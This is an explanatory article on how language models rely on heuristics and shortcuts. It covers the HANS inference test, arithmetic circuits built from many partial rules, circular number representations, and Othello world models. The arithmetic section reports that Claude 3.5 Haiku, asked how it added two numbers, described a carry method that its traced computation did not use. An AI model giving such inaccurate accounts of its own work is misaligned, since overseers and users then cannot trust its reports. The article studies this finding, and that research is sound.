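# Heuristics in large language models and the errors they produce

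## What a heuristic is in a language model and how one is detected

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A heuristic in such a model is a partial rule that gives the right answer in most training cases but does not guarantee it. Heuristics account for some of what language models get right and some of their fluent but wrong answers, including some hallucinations, which are plausible, confidently stated falsehoods.

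Programmers use heuristics, rules that usually work, where no practical method works on every case. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, gives the example of compilers, the programs that translate and check code. No compiler can establish for every program whether it will ever stop, so compilers rely on heuristics. Valiant calls this principled when people can state exactly what they want and have some reason to think that no method delivers it every time. Text prediction meets that standard, which is why readers can count on smooth prose. Valiant argues that there is no comparable basis for trusting what the prose asserts. Engineers choose a compiler's heuristics and can look them up, but a language model's heuristics come out of training, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they are.

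### From text to the next token

A model first cuts its input into tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. It replaces every token with a long list of numbers, a vector, and the layers of the network then revise these vectors one after another. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. In a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer's computation as a running sum. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, the layer adds two updates to them:

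$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first update, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for every token up to that point and brings in their contents in proportion to the weights. In "The doctor was paid by the actor", this lets the position of "actor" take in information from "paid" and "by". The second update comes from a feed-forward layer (the MLP in the formula), which works on each position separately. It transforms what attention has gathered and often retrieves stored facts. Its individual units are called neurons, and researchers can read and change their activity.

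After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. A logit is the same kind of number whether a stored fact, a calculation or a loose association produced it, so the text does not show which one did.

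Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern all these steps. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Later, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that models pick up human errors of judgement from pretraining text and that training on feedback can amplify the raters' biases.

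Reasoning models are further trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps because a model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform while predicting one token, and a step it has written down becomes input for the next pass. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, compare the written steps to an external memory. The survey finds that they help greatly in mathematics and symbolic logic, but often negligibly on questions that mainly require knowledge.

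### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose a developer trains a small model only to determine whether a given year had a 29 February. The training questions cover the years 1901 to 2016, and each includes a list of that year's major events. Quite different procedures would do well on these questions.

The model could memorise the answers, storing "1924, yes", "1925, no" and so on. It would then be right about every training year but have no stored answer for 2032. It could instead carry out an algorithm, a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of its kind. The algorithm for leap years is to check that the year divides by 4 and, if it also divides by 100, that it divides by 400.

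A model that checked only whether the year divides by 4 would be using a heuristic. The rule is right for every year in the training set and wrong for 1900 and 2100. Or the model could answer "yes" whenever the list of events mentions the Summer Olympics. That is a shortcut, meaning a heuristic that relies on a cue which merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. Over the 116 training years it fails only for 1916, 1940 and 1944, when war cancelled the Games. It fails again for 2021, when Tokyo held the Games a year late. Divisibility by 4 is at least part of what makes a year a leap year, while the Olympics have nothing to do with it. (In real models the line is often less clean, because a cue can be partly relevant.)

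The training loss depends only on the probability $p$ of the correct token, so it is the same for the real rule and a heuristic that gives the same predictions. The gradient that raises that token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is very small once the divide-by-4 rule has brought $p$ to 0.99. No year between 1901 and 2016 contradicts the rule, so the data gives the model no training signal to learn the exception for century years. Barez and colleagues report that networks learn simple statistics of their data, such as which tokens tend to occur together, before they learn more complex structure. A simple cue that predicts well can therefore remove most of the error that would have driven the model to learn the real rule.

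This outcome is common but not inevitable. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which small transformers, trained from scratch on symbolic reasoning, switched from memorised answers to a general procedure after long training. They switched sooner when the data included more examples that required combining facts.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the usual reference for the whole phenomenon, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network learned where in the picture each shape appeared, so its accuracy fell to chance when they varied the positions. Their definition of a shortcut is wider than the one used here. It covers any rule that passes tests resembling the training data but fails under other conditions, so it would include the divide-by-4 rule.

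### Evidence from the model's answers

One way to find out which rule a model follows is to change a detail in the question and see whether the answer changes. The basic tool is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one small detail that should change the answer. For example, one prompt can ask whether 2096 is a leap year and the other whether 2100 is. A model that answers yes to both is behaving as the divide-by-4 rule predicts. The reverse test changes a detail that should not affect the answer, for instance by adding the Olympics to the events of 2023. Both tests need only the model's answers, so outsiders can run them on commercial models whose internals are closed.

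If the answer consistently changes with the cue across many pairs of otherwise identical prompts, the cue causally influences the answer. This doesn't show how the model computes the answer, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can give identical answers and compute them in radically different ways. Correct answers are even weaker evidence, because test questions can end up in training data, and even a single copy can inflate a model's score.

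Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the model may lack knowledge that the question requires, or the question may confuse people as well. A good behavioural test therefore predicts which wrong answer a given heuristic would produce and on which items. For doubtful cases, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology and recommend not crediting a machine with a high-level ability where a shortcut would explain the result. This is a sensible guard against overclaiming, but it can't settle an individual case, because a model that solves a problem properly and a model with a very good heuristic may pass the same test.

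### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a heuristic directly. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a recognisable concept. A circuit is the set of internal components that together carry out one task.

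The simplest internal test is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to extract a piece of information from the model's internal activity. In the leap-year case, a researcher would give the model a few thousand different years, record the vectors they produce at some layer, label each year by whether it is divisible by 100, and train the classifier on most of them. If it labels the remaining years correctly, information about divisibility by 100 is present at that layer.

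A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives two other explanations. The information may be present in the activity without affecting the output, or the probe may be powerful enough to work out the property itself from other cues. Simple probes are less likely to do this, and Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports the common view that a linear probe is more likely than a complex one to pick out features the model uses. But any probe can still find information that has no effect on the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes that probing cannot determine whether a model needs a property for its task.

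To show that a model uses a heuristic, researchers have to intervene. Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. Barez and colleagues measure a component's necessity as the share of performance lost when a neutral reference value replaces its activity, and its sufficiency as the share that remains when such values replace the activity of everything else. They recommend comparing the result with the ablation of randomly chosen components and also testing unrelated tasks, because damaging a model tends to lower its performance in general.

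Activation patching copies internal activity from one prompt into the run of another, to see what causes the answer. Say the leap-year model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for 2023 and 0.9 for 2024. A researcher copies the activity of one component from the 2024 run into the 2023 run, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.7. The patch has then recovered

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.75$$

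of the difference, which is good evidence that this component carries much of what separates the two answers.

A model's internal activity can show whether it used a shortcut or worked through intermediate steps, even when its answer is correct. Asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model can reach "Paris" by first identifying France, or directly from the strong association between the tower and the city. In work that Pan and colleagues review, researchers decoded the hidden activity on two-step questions like this one. They found a representation of the linking item (here, France) when the model combined facts, but not when it relied on the direct association. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when questions open to such associations were removed.

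Interventions also have limits. Models often process the same information in several places, so if performance survives an ablation, the model can do without the component but may still normally use it. A patch with a large effect may capture only a small part of the mechanism, and it shows where a computation happens but not how it works. The most complete explanations so far are of narrow tasks such as arithmetic, where researchers have traced the circuit down to individual neurons.

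### An early demonstration: the HANS test of 2019

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) was the first well-known demonstration of such heuristics in language models, and it used only behavioural evidence. The models it tested are tiny by current standards, but later studies still borrow its design. It examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Models of the time did well on MNLI, the standard collection of such pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models relied on word overlap, answering "implied" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise.

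The overlap rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". Training on MNLI does little to correct this error, because 2,158 of its 392,702 training pairs fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise is negated ("I don't care" against "I care"), so a model could handle them with a second crude rule about the word "not" and keep the first.

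The researchers built a diagnostic set, HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis reuses words from the premise, and the implication holds in exactly half of the pairs. Besides general overlap, HANS tests two narrower versions of the rule. One accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the other accepts any that is a complete grammatical phrase within it. To keep the test fair, the researchers chose words that made every sentence plausible. Where an item depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

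BERT was the strongest of the four models tested. It is a transformer from Google that was trained to fill in hidden words in text. After further training on MNLI, it scored 84% on ordinary MNLI items. Its scores on HANS were as follows.

| Rule | A false conclusion the rule allows | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
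| Unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Complete phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

The separate scores for the six cells show that BERT answered "implied" almost every time. On passive sentences like the one about the doctor, where the rule gives the wrong answer, it scored 0%. Guessing would give 50% in every cell, so the average of about 55% would, on its own, suggest that BERT found the items hard and answered at random.

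Difficulty alone does not seem to explain BERT's errors. People recruited online found the items harder than MNLI, with 76% correct, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of item (75% and 77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues also thought it unlikely that BERT had no grasp of subjects and objects, because the same model had done well on tests of grammatical agreement, which require that distinction. They thought BERT had the information, but that MNLI lacked clear evidence that it mattered for inference.

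The retraining results partly support them. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's scores on HANS rose to about 100%, with no loss on MNLI. But when they left out the passive premises that imply their hypotheses and kept the ones that don't, BERT scored 0% on the omitted kind. It had apparently replaced one heuristic with another, that a passive premise implies nothing.

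Larger models did better on HANS, but unevenly across the three types of item. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots of that period on HANS items without any special training. Where the rules fail, GPT-4 got 100% of the overlap items right, 73.5% of those with an unbroken run of words and 80% of those with a complete phrase. Llama 2 13B, a much smaller open model, scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%, and the last two scores are close to BERT's. GPT-4's perfect score should be treated with some caution because HANS had been public for years and its templates may well have been in the training data. The bias also persisted in newer work, as the baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS items as implied.

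### Shortcut, missing fact or rewarded guess

HANS isolates one cause of error because the premise contains everything needed for the answer. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't contain the information needed to answer them, so a wrong answer can have other causes. For example, a chatbot might confidently give the wrong birth year for a minor novelist.

The model may not have retained enough from training to determine the year. It may have the fact but fail to give it because of a shortcut. For example, if the novelist shares a surname with a famous writer, the model may give the famous writer's year instead. Or training may have rewarded guessing, if a wrong year scored no worse than an abstention such as "I don't know".

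These explanations predict different things. If a shortcut caused the error, removing the cue should restore the right answer, so the model should answer correctly when the question identifies the novelist by book title instead of surname. If the model lacks the fact, rewording the question won't help, but supplying the year in the prompt will. If the error comes from a learned habit of guessing, changing the reward should turn some wrong answers into abstentions without adding any correct ones.

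The causes can also combine to produce a single error. In the novelist's case, the missing fact would explain why the model could not give the right year, the reward for guessing would explain why it gave a year at all, and the shortcut would explain why it gave that particular year. Fixing one cause leaves the others in place, so a model that has learned to abstain when it lacks a fact can still answer wrongly when it has the fact but a misleading cue outweighs it.

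## Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a convenient first case because a question such as "226 − 68 =" contains everything needed for the answer. A model could recall stored results, carry out an algorithm such as the column method that children learn, or rely on heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) looked inside four models (Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B, and the older open models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) to find out which method they use. It concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each only make some answers more likely but together usually determine the answer.

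### From the whole model to a few thousand neurons

Every prompt consisted of four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=". The researchers chose numbers small enough that every operand and answer was a single token, so the model had to produce the complete answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out steps. They used 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations to find the relevant components and another 100 to test the result, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly.

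They then applied activation patching to one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time, replacing its activity with that from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama 3 8B, the first feed-forward layer adds information about each number, such as its rough size or last digit, to that number's vector. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

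To check that these components are enough, the researchers replaced the activity of everything else with its average over many arithmetic prompts. They scored the outcome by dividing the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, which gives 1 when the model answers correctly. If $s$ stands for this score, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

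where $s_{\text{none}}$ is the score when averages replace every component. The circuit in Llama 3 8B reached 0.96 on average. That is high, but it doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the answers right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, $s$ is still 0.95.

Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit much further. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 across the 16 later layers. Each operation has its own set of neurons, and the sets for any two operations overlap by only about half.

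### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons, $\sum_n a_n v_n$, where $a_n$ is the activity of neuron $n$ on the prompt and $v_n$ is a fixed vector. Converting $v_n$ into logits shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers up to 300 and found that many neurons follow patterns that people can describe. Some respond to a range of numbers, some to a remainder and some to a digit in a certain place. Others respond when the two numbers are equal or, in division, when the result is one of a few values.

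For 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the 31 numbers in that range. Another responds when the result ends in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both rules.

A third neuron responds when the second number, divided by 50, leaves a remainder between 5 and 25. It is active here because 68 leaves 18. Since it depends on only one of the two numbers, it can't single out any results by itself. The researchers call such a rule indirect because it often supplies information for later layers. When the first number is 226, the second numbers that fit the rule give results of 1–21, 51–71, 101–121, 151–171 or 201–221. A later neuron that combined the first number with this neuron's output could therefore exclude 178, but not 168.

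Another rule has to separate 158 from 168. A rule for the tens digit would be enough, and the study found neurons that respond to single digits of the result, including one for sums with a 5 in the tens place. To see how the boosts add up, suppose that three rules (150 to 180, ends in 8, tens digit 5) each add the same amount $b$ to the logits of the numbers they fit, and that the only candidate answers are the numbers from 0 to 999.

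| Candidates | How many | Total boost |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | $3b$ |
| Numbers that fit two rules, such as 168, 155 and 258 | 20 | $2b$ |
| Numbers that fit one rule, such as 163, 148 and 350 | 188 | $b$ |
| All others | 791 | 0 |

The softmax then gives 158 a probability of

$$\frac{e^{3b}}{e^{3b} + 20e^{2b} + 188e^{b} + 791}$$

which is 11% for $b = 2$, 70% for $b = 4$ and 95% for $b = 6$. The number 158 comes first in each case, but its lead over the runners-up is only $b$. If the boosts are weak, a small push towards 168 from elsewhere in the model is enough to produce a wrong answer.

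The researchers automated the labelling of neurons. For each rule, they listed all the prompts it covers and took the same number of prompts on which a neuron was most active (or, for rules about the result, contributed most to the right answer). They gave the neuron that rule's label if at least 60% of the prompts were in both sets. This gave 91% of the 3,200 neurons at least one label, but the figure depends heavily on how many rules are on the list. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried the same procedure on 320 important neurons of Llama 3 8B, with rules only for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result, and labelled 66 of them (about 20%).

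### Switching rules off and steering the answer

To test whether the model uses these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given label. They then tested Llama 3 8B on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which the intact model had answered correctly.

| Operation | Intact model, all prompts | Rule off, prompts that fit it | Rule off, other prompts |
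|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97% | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 84% | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 92% | 78% | 91% |

Accuracy fell mostly on the prompts that matched the neurons' labels, though this pattern was much weaker for multiplication than for addition. Accuracy on the matching prompts stayed well above zero because other rules still applied to them. Many neurons also fail to respond to some of the prompts their rule covers, so the model didn't fully depend on those neurons.

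In a more demanding test, the researchers took a single prompt, used its numbers and correct result to work out which rules should apply, and switched off the neurons that best fit those rules. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The effect appeared in all four models, but it was weaker in Pythia and GPT-J. This is good evidence for the labels, because they predict which neurons matter for a sum before the researchers test it.

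Du and colleagues first confirmed that the ability is concentrated in a small set of neurons. Switching off their 320 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while switching off 320 random ones left it at 92.1%. They then tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. To turn 120 + 16 = 136 into 137, for example, they switched off the 50 neurons most important for results ending in 6 and set the 50 most important for results ending in 7 to their average activity when the answer does end in 7. Such changes produced the intended last digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. Random damage would be unlikely to produce the intended digit so often, so small groups of neurons do control individual digits.

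### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of applicable rules does not explain the errors. The total boost to the right answer was slightly smaller for these sums, either because the neurons responded weakly or because the vectors they added did little for the correct token. In the example above, this corresponds to $b$ being too small.

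The difference was slight and the sample small, so this explanation of the errors is plausible but not established. The comparison also measures only the support for the right answer, whereas a model errs when a wrong answer gets more support. A sum that fits many rules may also have many wrong answers with nearly as much support as the right one.

The researchers also checked whether the rules replaced an earlier method during training. They analyzed published copies of Pythia from training steps 23,000 to 143,000. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, so they found no sign of a separate algorithm that the rules later displaced. But by the end of training, Pythia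 answered only 30% of the addition prompts and 4% of the subtraction prompts correctly, so a model that learned arithmetic properly might develop differently.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how the model adds 36 and 59. To study features instead of single neurons, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which.

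The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", and then to one for "the sum is near 92". On another, features for the last digits lead to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and then to one for "the sum ends in 5". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

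When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But when they traced how it produced "95" in that conversation, they again found the features for rough size and last digit. Claude's description correctly includes 6 + 9 but replaces the rough estimate with a carry. The method it described does give 95, but Claude hallucinated having used it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to explain sums and to do them in different ways. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do them because correct predictions required it.

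The researchers' method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The stand-in also reproduces the model imperfectly. The account of 36 + 59 is therefore one example of what the model does, and it may omit other paths that contribute.

### Numbers as positions on circles

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must get information about the result from somewhere. Work on how models represent numbers supplies part of the answer. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) traced addition to Fourier features, parts of a number's representation that rise and fall at regular intervals as the number grows. The main evidence came from a model with extra training on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then examined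 GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without such training. They found that the vector for a number $a$ below 100 is well approximated by a combination of nine quantities:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100$$

Each $T$ corresponds to a circle that the number goes around once every $T$ steps. Together with the straight line for $a$ itself, these circles form a kind of helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock face. On the circle with $T = 10$, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, each step is 3.6 degrees, so an error of 10 degrees shifts the result by almost three. The $T = 100$ circle thus gives the rough size of the sum and the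 $T = 10$ circle gives its last digit, much like the two paths in Claude.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real vector for the first number with the nine-part approximation. The approximation raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the model combines the angles, but they suspect it uses an identity such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. The account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, and they think that model may use other methods too.

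Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism, in which many rules use them. The two accounts are compatible, because a neuron for "ends in 8" could respond to one direction on the circle with $T = 10$. Its response would fall to 81% of its peak for results ending in 7 or 9 and would be lowest for results ending in 3, on the opposite side. Steering experiments by Du and colleagues partly match this. They could change a final 0 to a 1 in 98.6% of cases but to a 4 in only 29.9%, and they suspect that the circular arrangement is the reason. The arrangement can't fully explain the results, because changing a final 2 to a 7, directly opposite, worked in 83.8% of cases.

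The circles also reveal a gap in the ablation evidence, which shows that the model needs the neurons but not that the rules do the calculation. If earlier layers compute the sum and later neurons only convert it into tokens, switching off those neurons would still ruin the answer.

### Symbols, word problems and Python

People rarely type bare sums, but Claude at least sometimes uses the same components in other kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in tables, astronomical measurements and academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

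In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three small Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of the multiplications as symbols, 96.9% as Python and 65.3% as word problems.

The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and looked for those that ranked high in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, shared circuits of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance when the researchers replaced the other neurons in the later layers with averages. Removing the shared neurons destroyed most of the performance.

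Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying that of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that failures arise mostly because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, rather than because each format has its own circuit.

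The finding that the formats share neurons seems well supported. The repairs explain less about why the model fails, because by that stage the successful run has largely worked out the answer, so copying its neurons also copies the answer. The model may have gone wrong earlier, for example by misreading which numbers in a word problem to multiply. It is also unclear to what extent the shared neurons play the same role in each format. On average, only 30.6% of them were assigned exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped considerably.

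### Whether the rules add up to an algorithm

Critics of the "bag of heuristics" description can point out that partial rules may be exact when combined. Two different whole numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if a model has the correct last digit of a sum and an estimate that is off by less than 5, only one answer fits both. A model that always had both would be carrying out an algorithm, even though neither part is an algorithm by itself. For 36 + 59, the last digit is 5, so an estimate of 92 leads to 95. An estimate of 89 is off by 6 and would lead to 85, which is wrong by 10.

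GPT-J makes this kind of error. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when it gives a wrong number for a two-digit sum, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The errors were no more common on sums that involve a carry, as the 10-too-low errors would be if the model used the column method and forgot to carry. GPT-J's logits peak at every tenth number, so the most likely wrong answers are 10 away from the right one, and a general tilt towards smaller numbers makes the lower one more likely. The model is therefore more reliable on the last digit than on the rough size of the answer.

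Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, make the most detailed case for an orderly procedure. They looked in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B for groups of neurons that respond to the ones, tens or hundreds digits. They then replaced one group's activity during an addition with its activity from a different addition. For example, when they inserted the ones group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, such interventions produced exactly the intended number in 51% of additions for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons are fragments of these groups. In a small informal check, they found a neuron for even results in the ones group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

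The groups are far from compact. In Llama 3 8B, a group contains on average about 60% of a layer's neurons. More importantly, the main experiments used only sums without a carry, the only sums for which adding each column separately gives the right answer. In a follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues inserted activity from the ones column of 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The model then mostly favoured 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, over 582, which includes the carry. They infer that the model handles carries somewhere else. Where it does so, and how reliably, is not yet known, so for now the digit groups are themselves a set of partial rules.

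*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and describes a circuit that adds plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, using only 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, as a general and reliable algorithm. But it also describes the circuit as several parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone and give a clear answer only when combined. This is close to what Nikankin and colleagues call a bag of heuristics, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

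With numbers up to 300, Llama 3 8B gets 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong, and Llama 3 70B gets 27% of divisions wrong. These errors don't completely rule out an algorithm, since a correct procedure can fail if it works on imprecise quantities. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which the carry is a continuous quantity that the model rounds imperfectly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats the question as open.

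Current evidence suggests that the better models add small numbers using something close to an algorithm built from heuristics, while their multiplication and division often fall short of one. The rules for size and last digit are not shortcuts in either case, since the last digits of two numbers, for example, determine the last digit of their sum.

### Longer numbers and written steps

All of these results come from small whole numbers, and nearly all from models that produce the answer as one token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that this restriction keeps the process of writing a number over several tokens from obscuring the circuit. It also notes that GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens, so researchers can't run the same experiment on those models.

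Google's Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time, so for 347 + 231 it first has to produce only the "5". Baeumel and colleagues found that at this step many neurons respond to the hundreds digits, a smaller and shorter-lived group responds to the tens, and none respond to the ones. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might not apply to models like this, because the column method depends on separating a number into digits, which these models already do.

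The experiments also did not let the models write out intermediate steps, as reasoning models can, or use a calculator or programming tool, as many deployed systems can. When a model writes out the steps, each column becomes a one-digit sum and the carry appears in the text. If Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out the columns for 36 + 59 before answering, its explanation that it carried the 1 could be largely accurate.

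## Game boards and street maps learned from sequences

Unlike the numbers in a sum, the situation in a board game or on a taxi ride changes with every move, so a model that predicts legal moves needs some way to account for those changes. It could use a world model, an internal representation of the current state of whatever produces the sequence, such as the positions of the discs on a board. Or it could use rules that connect recent moves directly with likely next moves, without representing the board.

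The strongest evidence that transformers can go beyond such rules comes from small models that researchers trained on sequences whose structure they knew exactly. These models have the same basic design as chatbots and also learn by predicting the next token, but their vocabulary consists only of moves, directions or coordinates. Studying them can show what this kind of training is able to produce, but not whether ChatGPT or Claude has learned the same things.

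### An Othello board inside the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change to that colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on which squares each player holds, which a list of moves doesn't show directly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the squares played, without the rules or any picture of the board. Its top-ranked next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%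 on games absent from its training data.

They then trained probes to extract from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while a slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong. The complex probe still got about 25% wrong on an untrained copy of the model, so it had not simply worked out the board by itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that a linear probe's accuracy rises from about 75% to 99.6% if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no single direction in the model's activity stood for black throughout the game.

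To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the model's activity until the probe's output showed a different owner for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it proposed and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Rules that connect lists of moves directly with next moves can't easily explain this, since no legal list of moves leads to such a board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the model's activity.

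These edits are essential to the argument because a model can contain a readable board without using it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found this in a one-layer Othello model, whereas a four-layer model did use its board.

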